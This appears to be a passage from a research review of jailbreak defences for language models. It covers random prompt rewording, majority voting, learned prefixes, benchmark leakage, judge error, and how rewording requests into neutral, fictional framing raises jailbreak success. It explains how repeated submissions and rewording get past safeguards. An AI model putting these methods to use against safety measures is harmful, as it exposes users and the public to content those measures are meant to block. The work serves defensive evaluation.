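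A defence can make a model more vulnerable to real attackers, who have limited budgets and don't know the best prompt. Suppose an attacker could make a certain request with any of 1,000 prompts. One of them succeeds 90% of the time and each of the others 2%. The defender rewords every prompt, and each reworded version succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who picks a prompt at random now succeeds 10% of the time, up from about 2%.

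| Attacker | No defence | Every prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the best prompt, one try | 90% | 10% |
| Picks one prompt at random | 2.1% | 10% |
| Picks ten different prompts at random | 19% | 65% |

The inequality holds here, since the maximum falls from 90% to 10%. But the defence helps attackers who don't already have the rare prompt, because it rewords their prompts for them. They could have done this themselves if they had thought of it.

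Static evaluations mostly resemble the first row. Their attack prompts come from searches and collections that keep what worked on an undefended model, so almost any change is likely to make them less effective. By contrast, if a model refuses a plain harmful request nearly every time, T can hardly lower the success rate but could raise it a lot. This selection effect alone could make random edits look protective in SmoothLLM's tests and harmful in Best-of-N's. A defence therefore needs testing on plain harmful requests as well as on known jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues did this for retokenisation and found the small rise in compliance described earlier.

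### Repeated draws

A random transformation also gives the attacker a new draw each time they send the same prompt. Suppose a model always refuses a certain prompt in its original form, but answers 5% of the randomly altered versions. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The attacker doesn't have to search for anything, or even edit the text.

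An attacker may get past a randomised defence by repeating the same attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks as N grows. They compared randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, with a version that uses the same noise every time. The fixed version gives the same answer however often the attacker submits the same image. The randomised version became less accurate under repetition, even with votes over 100 copies.

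They also tested whether fixing the noise makes a defence easier to break with a gradient-based attack. For smoothing, fixing the noise made no difference once the vote used about five copies, which suggests that the protection came from combining several answers rather than from unpredictability. But a defence that removes noise with a diffusion model kept 88% accuracy with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns.

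With language models, a fixed rule such as AlcaTRAz's only stops an attacker from getting a new transformation by resubmitting the same prompt. The model's own sampling still varies between attempts, and the attacker can change a word or two to get a different T(x).

A majority vote is a much stronger remedy when each altered copy seldom succeeds. With 11 copies, at least six have to produce harmful answers. If each does so 5% of the time, the binomial formula behind SmoothLLM gives

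$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{11-k}\approx 0.0000058$$

or about six in a million. Over 20 submissions the chance of a harmful answer is about 0.01%, compared with 64% without the vote. To get back to 64%, the attacker would have to submit the prompt about 177,000 times.

Voting becomes less effective quickly as each copy becomes more likely to produce a harmful answer. If each copy does so 30% of the time, the vote fails 7.8% of the time, and an attacker who submits the prompt 20 times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Voting therefore suits prompts that the model normally refuses but occasionally answers after an edit. It does much less against a readable jailbreak that still works after most edits.

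Whether a transformation protects or weakens a model depends a lot on who chooses among the samples. A Best-of-N attacker keeps the most harmful answer, while SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. In Hsu and colleagues' paired methods, JUMP similarly looks for the added text most likely to work, while DUMP selects the least harmful option.

### Defences that left more fully harmful answers

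The AlcaTRAz comparison provides the most direct evidence that a defence can increase harm. Two of the rival defences lowered the mean harm score but raised the share of answers scoring 8 to 10. The table shows the distribution of scores, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Defence | Scores 0–2 | Scores 3–7 | Scores 8–10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% | 6.65 |
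| RA-LLM | 40.2% | 7.1% | 52.7% | 5.52 |
| Goal Prioritization | 31.9% | 13.3% | 54.8% | 5.98 |

Both defences left few answers in the middle of the scale. Refusals replaced most of them, which lowered the mean, but the most harmful group also grew. If every row covers the same prompts, at least 2.9% of them moved into that group under RA-LLM and at least 5.0% under Goal Prioritization. The real numbers are probably higher, because prompts leaving the group offset prompts entering it. For an operator who worries mainly about the worst answers, both defences are slightly worse than no defence, despite their better averages.

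The papers that introduced the two methods reported large improvements. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop in the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. It also found that stronger models were easier to steer towards safety, because they follow instructions better. Some of the 33 models in the AlcaTRAz comparison have as few as half a billion parameters, so they may have followed the safety instruction poorly. That could explain a small benefit, but not an increase in harm. The instruction also sharply lowered scores on harmless questions, so it did make the models more reluctant in general, which makes it strange that they gave more fully harmful answers. Because the instruction sits in the system prompt, the inequality above doesn't rule out a real increase in harm, even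 for the best attack.

The RA-LLM result is stranger still. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, describe a procedure that uses altered prompts only as a check:

1. Send the original prompt to the model. If the answer contains a typical refusal phrase, refuse.
2. Otherwise, make several copies of the prompt with randomly chosen tokens removed, and send each to the model. The first ten or so tokens of each response are enough to detect a refusal.
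3. If the share of refusals is above a small threshold, refuse. Otherwise return the answer to the original prompt.

The threshold is above zero because deletions can confuse the model about a harmless question. In Cao and colleagues' example, "Do you like apples?" becomes "Do you apples?", and the model may say it can't answer.

Under this procedure, the user receives either a refusal or the answer that the undefended model would have given, so the defence can't turn a refused prompt into an answered one. This guarantee is stronger than the inequality because it holds for each prompt individually, not just for the best one. It also holds under repeated submissions, since no submission is more likely to succeed than it would be without the defence. The procedure requires some short extra calls and causes some unnecessary refusals.

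As published, RA-LLM should not have raised the share of fully harmful answers except by chance, and the 2.9-point increase is far too large to be chance across nearly 850,000 responses. Reš and colleagues may have sent the shortened prompt to the model and scored the answer to that. They describe RA-LLM as a perturbation defence based on dropping tokens, which would fit both this procedure and the published one. If they did this, the increase may be evidence that random deletions can weaken refusals, but it would not be evidence against RA-LLM as Cao and colleagues designed it. The code from Reš and colleagues is public, so other researchers can check which procedure they used.

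The sampling settings or the maximum response length may also have differed between conditions. The set of prompts is slightly uncertain, because the paper describes the pooled results once as covering 22 attacks and once as covering 23 conditions, including plain requests. If only the undefended figure included the plain requests, that difference could account for at most 2.3 points of the increase, which is most of the increase under RA-LLM but less than half of that under Goal Prioritization.

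The judge is another possible cause. Its scores differed from the human consensus by 1.42 points on average, so a change in the answers' style could move many of them across the boundary between 7 and 8. Some of the fall in the mean score may also come from shorter refusals instead of safer behaviour. A model's own refusal often includes general advice, which the judge might give a middling score, whereas a standard refusal message would score close to zero. The undefended models' scores are consistent with this. Their median on plain harmful requests was no higher than 4, but only 6.1% of all their answers scored between 0 and 2.

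AlcaTRAz lowered the share of fully harmful answers, but Reš and colleagues also report rare cases in which the undefended model refused a prompt and the defended model did not. They give no count, and an answer that scored just above zero may be only barely relevant. Some of these cases would also have occurred if the researchers had sampled a second answer from the undefended model.

A paired experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would sample several answers to every prompt with and without the defence, at the same settings, and count the prompts that moved from refusal to a harmful answer. They would then compare that count with the number of prompts that made the same change between two undefended runs. Any excess would measure how often the transformation itself weakens the model, which cannot be calculated from the mean score or the overall distribution.

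## What a small training sample can and cannot teach

A transformation learned from sample prompts has to work in conditions the sample didn't cover. A new prompt may ask for something else (a new request) or disguise the request in a way the sample didn't include (a new attack family). The user may also send it to a different model (a new target model), and a different judge may score the answer. A transformation can work under one of these changes and fail under another, so saying that a defence generalises is of little use without saying which changes it generalises to.

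AlcaTRAz's tests cover two of the four. Reš and colleagues built the 230 training prompts from ten requests, one from each category of the cybersecurity benchmark CySecBench. Each request appears in 23 forms, once plain and once under each of 22 attacks.

| | Training | Testing | New in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10, all on cybersecurity | 1,120 others, 620 of them on general harms | yes |
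| Attacks | 22 | the same 22 | no |
| Target models | not named | 33 | all or nearly all |
| Judge | Gemma 3 (12B) | the same | no |

This is a serious test because it mostly uses topics and models that the search had never used. The rule lowered the median harm score for 21 of the 23 forms. But the 22 attacks fall into seven families, and the search had used all of them, so the results don't show how the rule would perform against a new family.

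### How much 230 prompts can show

The 230 prompts carry less information than 230 unrelated requests would, because they are 10 requests written in 23 forms each. If a model rarely refuses a request, it will probably answer most forms of that request, so the last few forms add little to what the first few showed.

Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. Suppose n prompts come in groups of m, and the results for any two prompts in a group have correlation ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth only

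$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. If ρ is 0.5, AlcaTRAz's sample is worth 230/12, or about 19. The 0.5 is an assumption, since Reš and colleagues don't report the correlation. A value of 0.1 would give 72, and a value of 1 would give 10, one for each request.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured success rate is likely to stray from the true one. If p is the true rate for a fixed rule and p̂ the rate measured on n independent prompts, then

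$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error at 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

This is about 9 percentage points for 230 independent prompts and 31 for 19.

The formula applies to a rule chosen before anyone looks at the results. AlcaTRAz's search instead scored 5,250 candidates over 105 generations and kept the best. The top score in such a search usually reflects luck as well as quality. Luck matters more because a model's answers vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a model answered the same prompt ten times, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the minimum to the maximum.

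If the K candidates were a list fixed in advance, dividing the 5% among them would give a margin that covers all of them at once:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Independent observations | One fixed rule | Best of 5,250 fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 9 points | 16 points |
| 19 | 31 points | 57 points |
| 10 | 43 points | 78 points |

The last row treats the average over each request's 23 forms as one observation. It is the safest row because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, which an effective sample size only approximates. The same margins apply to AlcaTRAz's harm scores as a share of their 0-to-10 scale, so a margin of 16 points is 1.6 on that scale. For comparison, the rule lowered the mean harm score by about 2.2 in testing.

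Even the right-hand column is too optimistic. The search bred each generation from the rules that had scored best on the same 230 prompts, so the list of candidates depended on the data. A valid bound must cover every rule the search could have produced. Three insertions of three characters each, chosen from 28 symbols, allow about 10 trillion combinations, not counting the choice of positions. With K that large, the margin is 27 points for 230 independent prompts and 94 for 19, which is almost no guarantee. The bound also assumes that future requests resemble a random sample from the same source, but these ten requests were all about cybersecurity.

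The bounds describe the worst case, so the rule may still work well. The test on new requests is much better evidence of its performance than any calculation from the training prompts. For a rule fixed before testing, 1,120 independent requests give a margin of about 4 points, even if each request counts only once. The wide margins of the bounds matter most to an operator who fits a rule on a small sample and deploys it without such a test.

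Reš and colleagues could also have drawn a more informative sample without more model calls. Using a different set of ten requests for each of the 23 forms would still make 230 prompts, but with 230 separate requests instead of ten.

These bounds do not cover an attacker who picks prompts after seeing the rule, however large the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over prompts drawn without regard to the rule, but this attacker looks for prompts the rule misses. If a rule stops 99% of the jailbreaks in a large collection, an attacker who can work out which ones it misses will send one of those. Even an attacker who draws from the collection at random has a 95% chance of finding one within about 300 tries.

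### New requests and new target models

What a method learns from a small sample seems to carry over more easily to new requests than to other kinds of new cases. JUMP's learned texts worked about as well on held-out requests as on those used to find them. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a defence that works inside a model for images and text. The researchers estimated one direction in the model's internal representations from 50 jailbreak and 50 refusal samples from a single category of harm. On four other categories, the average attack success rate was within 1.8 points of the rate with the original direction. Estimating a single direction leaves less room for overfitting than searching through thousands of rules.

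A prefix tuned on one model can also protect another. In 2024, Mo and colleagues tuned a PAT prefix on Llama-3-8B and put it in front of prompts to Vicuna-7B, which cut GCG's success rate from 92% to 2%. They also tested prefixes from four open models on one another, against GCG, PAIR and an attack that supplies examples of compliance. Success rates fell in every pairing, and were lowest when the prefix had been tuned on the model it was protecting.

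They also tuned a prefix on two Vicuna models together and used it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attack columns below are averages over five attacks, calculated from their results.

| Defence | GPT-3.5, attacks | GPT-3.5, MMLU | GPT-4, attacks | GPT-4, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 64.6 | 15.2% | 78.8 |
| Handwritten reminder | 6.4% | 54.6 | 4.2% | 75.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.8% | 50.5 | 2.4% | 63.5 |
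| PAT prefix from Vicuna | 2.6% | 60.8 | 0.8% | 77.3 |

The prefix clearly transferred, but an untrained reminder achieved most of the same reduction. The learned prefix preserved more of the models' usefulness than the reminder did, but it still lowered GPT-3.5's MMLU score by 3.8 points, whereas a prefix tuned on Vicuna-7B had lowered that model's score by only 0.3. The GCG test was also less independent of the training than it looks, because Mo and colleagues had made the GCG suffixes on the same two Vicuna models as the prefix.

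Transfer looks less dependable across a wider range of models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. Their defence puts one example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples on 99 attacks, kept the example that worked best, and reused it on other models.

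The benefit was smaller when the models were less similar, as measured by their answers to a common set of prompts. An example chosen on the most similar model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 for one chosen on a model from the same provider. Under the keyword judge, examples chosen on a random other model showed no statistically significant advantage over examples picked at random, so searching on a poorly matched model may help very little.

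The examples also made the models refuse harmless prompts. When models used the example chosen for them, the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks that had played no part in choosing the example, harmful answers fell by about as much as answers to harmless prompts, as one would expect if the example made the model refuse more prompts of every kind. Reš and colleagues' rule did much better in this respect, at least on short questions.

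The target model's safety training matters too. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, report that fixed strings such as those from PAT and RPO do worse on models with weak safety training. They propose a rival method that computes a different protective signal for each prompt, so they have a stake in the comparison. But their result is consistent with the failure of RPO's suffix on Starling-7B, which seldom refused.

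### Attack families left out of training

To test AlcaTRAz on new attack families, Reš and colleagues could leave out one of the seven families, run the search on the other six, and repeat this for each family. The seven searches would need about 7.3 million calls to the target model, less than twice the number of responses the team collected for its five test conditions. Helm and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 1.5 million calls. At that price, the searches would cost about $5,000, plus the cost of the judge's calls.

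PAT provides some evidence of this kind for added text. Mo and colleagues trained its prefix against only an optimised attack string, but also tested it against handwritten jailbreaks. On GPT-3.5, the prefix cut the success rate of Base64-encoded requests from 32% to 2%, compared with 13% under the handwritten reminder and 11% under SmoothLLM. It cut the rate for Bengali requests from 13% to 0%. Mo and colleagues suggest the prefix works across encodings and languages because it is gibberish rather than plain English.

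Most of the recent tests are of defences that change the model or add a detector, so they give only indirect evidence about rewriting prompts. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) gives one of the more detailed breakdowns. The researchers fine-tuned a model on four attack families and tested it on those four and nine others.

| Attacks | In training? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text injection | yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
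| Other sentences | no | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Obfuscated or full of labels | no | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Descriptions and decoys | no | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Unicode and floods | no | 25.4% | 20.2% |

Protection carried over well to the unseen sentence attacks, which presumably resemble the text injections in training, but hardly at all to attacks that use unusual characters or flood the input. An average over all nine unseen attack families would hide this difference.

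The choice of training family mattered more than the number of families. Training on a single text-injection family lowered the success rate of unseen sentence attacks by 30.0 points, as much as training on all four families did. Training on another single family lowered it by only 4.5 points and raised the success rate of unseen flood attacks by 6.2 points. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a defence trained to reason about how attacks disguise requests. The defence handled unseen attacks well when trained on material from ReNeLLM and an attack that hides requests in code, but less well when trained on material from PAIR and an attack that reverses text.

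*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Its defence learns which attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) to strengthen or weaken. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and 96.58% after training on three kinds of harmful prompt, including two kinds of jailbreak. This is probably because the method learns to recognise harmful requests, which stay harmful however they are disguised. AlcaTRAz can't benefit in the same way, because its rule inserts punctuation at the same relative positions whatever the prompt is about. Such a rule can only exploit how attacks are constructed, which may differ in a new family.

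*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents CC-Delta, a defence that finds features inside a model that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then pushes those features back. The researchers fitted it on five template attacks and tested it on different requests under seven other attacks, plus PAIR. On the unseen attacks, it gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than the strongest comparable method on all four models. That comparison does not establish that CC-Delta lost little protection on new attacks.

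CC-Delta's training sample was also much more varied than AlcaTRAz's. It paired 404 requests with five attacks each, making 2,020 prompts. Assuming the same correlation of 0.5, these are equivalent to about 673 independent prompts, compared with AlcaTRAz's 19.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the best score in any of these tests, but also the hardest to interpret. It tests a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, so the unseen one may share a lot with the rest. Such scores can also reflect the choice of data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns that if a dataset contains only malicious or only benign prompts,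 a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack.

Regular retraining only partly solves the problem of new attack families. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a continuously retrained detector with a monitor designed to isolate the adversarial part of each prompt. On GCG and AutoDAN attacks that were new to both, the monitor caught four times as many as the detector. Reš and colleagues suggest evolving their rule again as attacks change, but this has the same weakness, because the search can't respond to a new family until examples of it reach the training sample.

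### New judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that judges disagree partly because they define success differently. A defence's advantage under one judge may therefore shrink under another. In Helm and colleagues' experiment, choosing a defence from the most similar model beat choosing one from the same provider by 4.1 points under a keyword judge, but by only 0.9 points under a language model judge.

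Some attacks that unfold over several messages also use a judge, which scores each answer so that the attacker can decide what to send next. *D-Judge* (2026) tests a defence that rewrites the target model's answers to mislead that judge. The defence cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. AlcaTRAz's rule was trained and tested with the same judge, so its results don't show how much its performance would change with a different one.

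### What each side needs from its sample

The same sampling error harms a defender much more than an attacker. Suppose an attacker learns a rewrite that succeeds on 50% of the sample but only 19% of new requests, a difference of 31 points. If all the requests are equally hard, the attacker needs about five tries per success instead of two. Now suppose a defender learns a rule that lets through 5% of the attacks in the sample but 36% of new ones, also a difference of 31 points. The attacker can also see which attempts worked and reuse them, while the defender often can't tell which attacks got past the rule.

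Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, found this asymmetry even when they tried only to stop a model from helping users make a bomb. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks covering many kinds of harm. A classifier flagged as harmful 338 of the responses that PAIR drew from the original model, but only one from the three fine-tuned versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. But a different kind of prompt, written by hand, succeeded in one, five and six out of ten tries against the three versions.

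Wang and colleagues also built a classifier that missed only one of 321 existing jailbreaks. They still counted the classifier as broken because that jailbreak worked consistently and anyone could reuse it. In a public challenge, participants found six ways past the defence in more than 3,000 attempts. That success rate, about 0.2%, would look like a failed attack in a benchmark table.

The asymmetry is weaker when failed attempts are penalised, for instance when the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious prompts. An operator who mainly wants to reduce casual misuse can also accept a rule that fails fairly often. But where a single harmful answer does serious damage, a defence needs a higher success rate than an attack does. JUMP succeeded on half of the held-out requests to Llama 2, which is plenty for an attacker, but a defence that stopped only half of all attacks would offer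 little protection.

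## What is hidden when defence and attack share a benchmark

Most of the success rates compared so far come from a few public sets of requests, mainly AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Some researchers tune defences on these sets, others tune attacks on them, and both then report scores from the same sets. A method's score is usually too high when the test resembles its tuning data, and readers often can't tell by how much.

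### How tuning leaks into testing

The most obvious leak is through the requests. This may partly explain why RPO's suffix did so much better on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues trained the suffix on AdvBench requests, and JailbreakBench shares some behaviours with AdvBench.

Reš and colleagues kept AlcaTRAz's training and test prompts separate. However, the ten training requests came from CySecBench, which also supplied 500 of the 1,120 test requests. The published results combine these 500 with the other 620. Scoring the two groups separately would need no new model calls and would show whether the rule works better on requests from the benchmark it was trained on.

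Attack types can also leak from the training set to the test set, even when every request is new. A template attack wraps each request in the same long text. If the template has 300 words and each request has 12, a training prompt and a test prompt share about 96% of their words. AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation at relative positions, so the punctuation would land in nearly the same places in the template in both prompts. The search could therefore have learned to break particular templates, and this would appear in the test results as success on new prompts.

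A third leak occurs when the judge that guided the search also scores the test, as it did for AlcaTRAz.

The last leak is through settings, such as the length of a suffix or the number of copies. Choosing settings by test score makes the test part of the training. In Xiong and colleagues' three DPP runs on Llama 2, for example, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by about five points on average, but choosing the best run turned that loss into a small gain. Reš and colleagues chose AlcaTRAz's settings during preliminary development but don't say which prompts they used at that stage.

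*When Benchmarks Lie* indicates how much leakage can matter, though it tested detectors that classify prompts, not transformations. It measured each detector's AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. When training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, a detector built on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996. When the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its datasets didn't close the gap.

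A transformation can also score well because the benign and jailbreak datasets differ. AlcaTRAz's benign prompts were short Quora questions, whereas many jailbreak prompts are long. A rule that damaged long prompts and spared short ones would seem to distinguish attacks from benign prompts, even if it damaged long benign prompts as much as attacks.

### Repeated requests in AdvBench

Separating training requests from test requests helps less if the benchmark contains near-duplicates. AdvBench's released list has 520 instructions, though Zou and colleagues describe 500. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), 24 of the 520, or 4.6%, are slight variations on asking how to build a bomb.

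In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) searched for near-duplicates by converting each instruction into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing all the pairs. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, where 1 means identical, over 11% of the instructions match at least one other. At 0.95, over 45% do. At 0.85, about 89% do, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. When they grouped the matches at 0.9 and kept one instruction from each group, only 207 of the 520 instructions remained.

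The comparison with maths problems is a little unfair, because short instructions about crime are bound to resemble each other more than word problems about apples and trains do. Two instructions with similar vectors can also differ in how readily a model refuses them. Still, 207 is probably a better guide than 520 to how many different things AdvBench tests.

The duplicates weaken one of the more encouraging results for learned transformations, which is that JUMP's added texts worked about as well on held-out requests as on training requests. The training set seems to have contained 312 of AdvBench's 520 requests. If Hsu and colleagues chose them at random, a held-out request with a single near-duplicate had about a 60% chance that the duplicate was in the training set. Since over 45% of requests have at least one near-duplicate at a similarity of 0.95, at least 27% of the held-out requests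 (0.45 × 0.60) would have had one in training. JUMP may well work on new requests, but this test is weaker evidence of that than the scores suggest.

### The best of twenty equal settings

The bias from choosing settings by test score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of a defence, and attacks truly succeed 20% of the time against every one of them. The team scores each setting on 100 independent requests of its own. Each measured success rate then has a standard deviation of

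$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The best setting therefore appears to have a success rate of about

$$20\%-1.87\times 4\%\approx 12.5\%$$

The exact binomial calculation gives 12.8%. The team seems to have cut attacks by more than a third, but the rate for the winning setting would go back to 20% on new requests.

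Teams usually score all their settings on the same requests, which reduces the bias. A request that gets past one setting is likely to get past the others too, so part of the luck is shared. Shared luck moves all the scores together and can't help one setting beat another. If ρ is the correlation between two settings' results on the same request, p the true success rate and n the number of requests, the best of 20 settings appears to have a rate of about

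$$p-1.87\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

| Correlation between settings | Apparent rate of the best setting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.7% |
| 0.9 | 17.6% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the 100 requests happen to be easy to defend against, all 20 settings still look better than they are. With a correlation of 0.5, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Using the same requests makes it fairer to compare the settings with each other, but the team needs new requests to measure how good the winner is.

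Real settings differ in quality, so picking the best one often yields a better defence, but the bias exaggerates how much better it is.

The same bias can arise without any one team doing anything wrong. If 20 teams each test one defence on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, and readers only hear about the best result, the effect is the same as if one team had tried 20 settings and reported only the best. A benchmark can reserve some requests for testing, as HarmBench does, but those requests become less useful each time researchers use scores on them to choose between methods.

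### When both sides have tuned

Tuning an attack on a benchmark also makes it look better than it is, but here the measured success rate is too high instead of too low. If every setting of an attack truly succeeds 20% of the time, the best of 20 settings appears to succeed about 27.5% of the time. On the same benchmark, one team could report a 12.5% attack success rate against its defence and another could report 27.5% for its attack, when the true rate is 20% in both cases.

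A contest between two tuned methods is therefore weak evidence about either. If the defence succeeds, it may be strong, or its designers may have tried more settings, or the attack's settings may have suited only the undefended model. Results can change greatly under different conditions, as they did when Boreiko and colleagues retested PAIR and Xiong and colleagues retested RPO's suffix. Such retests aren't always neutral, since Xiong and colleagues were presenting a rival defence.

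Averaging over many attacks doesn't solve the problem. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and found that one category of attack could lose its advantage over another when they left out a single method. The success rate also varied with the language model that helped write the attack prompts. They therefore treat each result as a measurement of one combination of model, attack, defence, prompts and judge. They released the responses as well as the scores, so other researchers can judge the same responses again.

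### AlcaTRAz's judge

Reš and colleagues chose Gemma 3 12B as AlcaTRAz's judge from 15 open models by comparing the models' scores with those of five human raters on 1,104 examples, half malicious and half benign. Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.786 with the human consensus and differed from it by an average of 1.42 points on a scale of 0 to 10. The corresponding figures for people were 0.718 and 2.11.

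The average of five raters is less noisy than any one rater, so it is easier to agree with, and these figures don't mean that Gemma judges better than people do. The raters didn't agree closely with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.511. Reš and colleagues conclude that overall shifts in the scores are reliable but the score of any one response is not.

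The comparison with people also doesn't cover the responses that matter most. Reš and colleagues describe the malicious examples as coming from three attacks on eight models and don't mention any defence. The search then tried thousands of rules and kept those that lowered Gemma's scores. A rule could do this by making the target model refuse, or by making it give harmful answers that Gemma underrated. Let e₀ be the judge's average error without the defence, meaning its score minus the human score, and e₁ its average error with the defence. Then

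$$\text{measured reduction}=\text{true reduction}+e_0-e_1$$

The mean harm score fell by a measured 2.17 points. In the comparison with people, Gemma's scores were 0.14 points too high on average. If Gemma also scored the undefended test responses 0.14 points too high but scored the defended ones 0.86 points too low, the true reduction would be only 1.17 points.

The error seems unlikely to change that much, because the rule can only insert punctuation into the prompt and affects the judge only through the model's answer. The reduction is therefore probably mostly real. AlcaTRAz's lead over RA-LLM is less certain, because it is only about one point and RA-LLM wasn't tuned to Gemma's scores.

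Judges can be less reliable on attacks that use a judge in their search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to HarmBench requests. One of the attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, adds a judge's feedback to GCG's search. On Llama 3.1's responses to this attack, JailJudge's scores had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.64 for ordinary GCG.

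They also corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N jailbreaking from the highest success rate to the lowest. Hughes and colleagues read every response their classifier had flagged, so this result doesn't undermine their figures.

The title exaggerates how bad the judges are. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. The flagged responses were still a poor guide to harm. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or 22%. (The preprint gives this share as 78%, apparently because it swaps the two percentages.)

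### Removing the alarming words

AdvBench requests are also worded unusually. Many openly name the crime or say the user wants to avoid getting caught, which a careful attacker would be unlikely to do. Golchin and Wetter call such wording "triggering cues" and tested whether models refuse because of the cues or because of the harm.

The experiment used the 207 AdvBench requests that remained after removing near-duplicates, plus 200 from HarmBench. GPT-5.1 rewrote each request using eight worked examples. It replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved the request from the real world into an invented setting, such as a game. GPT-5.1 also judged the responses. A response to an original request counted as a success if it was unsafe, but a response to a rewritten request also had to be practical in the real world.

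| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Average of seven models | 5.38% | 86.79% | 13.79% | 79.83% |

These figures come from one rewrite per request. When Golchin and Wetter returned failed rewrites to GPT-5.1 for revision, the averages rose to 95.79% on AdvBench by the third version and 91.64% on HarmBench by the fifth. The higher figures are harder to interpret because the judge's verdicts determined which rewrites GPT-5.1 revised, and each request had several attempts.

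Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues cause most of the refusals. But their rewriting replaced the alarming words and also moved the request into a fictional setting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Fictional settings are an old jailbreak technique and might have raised the success rate even with the alarming words left in. An experiment that replaced the words but kept the request in the real world would show how much each change contributes.

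It is also uncertain how much of the original harm the rewritten requests keep. The judge compared each response with a description of the original harmful purpose, which guards against rewrites that drift to another subject. But it rated about 98% to 99% of the unsafe responses as practical, so requiring practicality excluded almost nothing. Three experts checked 100 responses, and the judge agreed with their majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. If about 85% of those responses were unsafe, as in the main results, a judge that called every response unsafe would have matched the majority on safety about as often. The experts agreed with one another only 77% of the time on practicality, so it isn't easy to judge whether advice for a game would work outside it.

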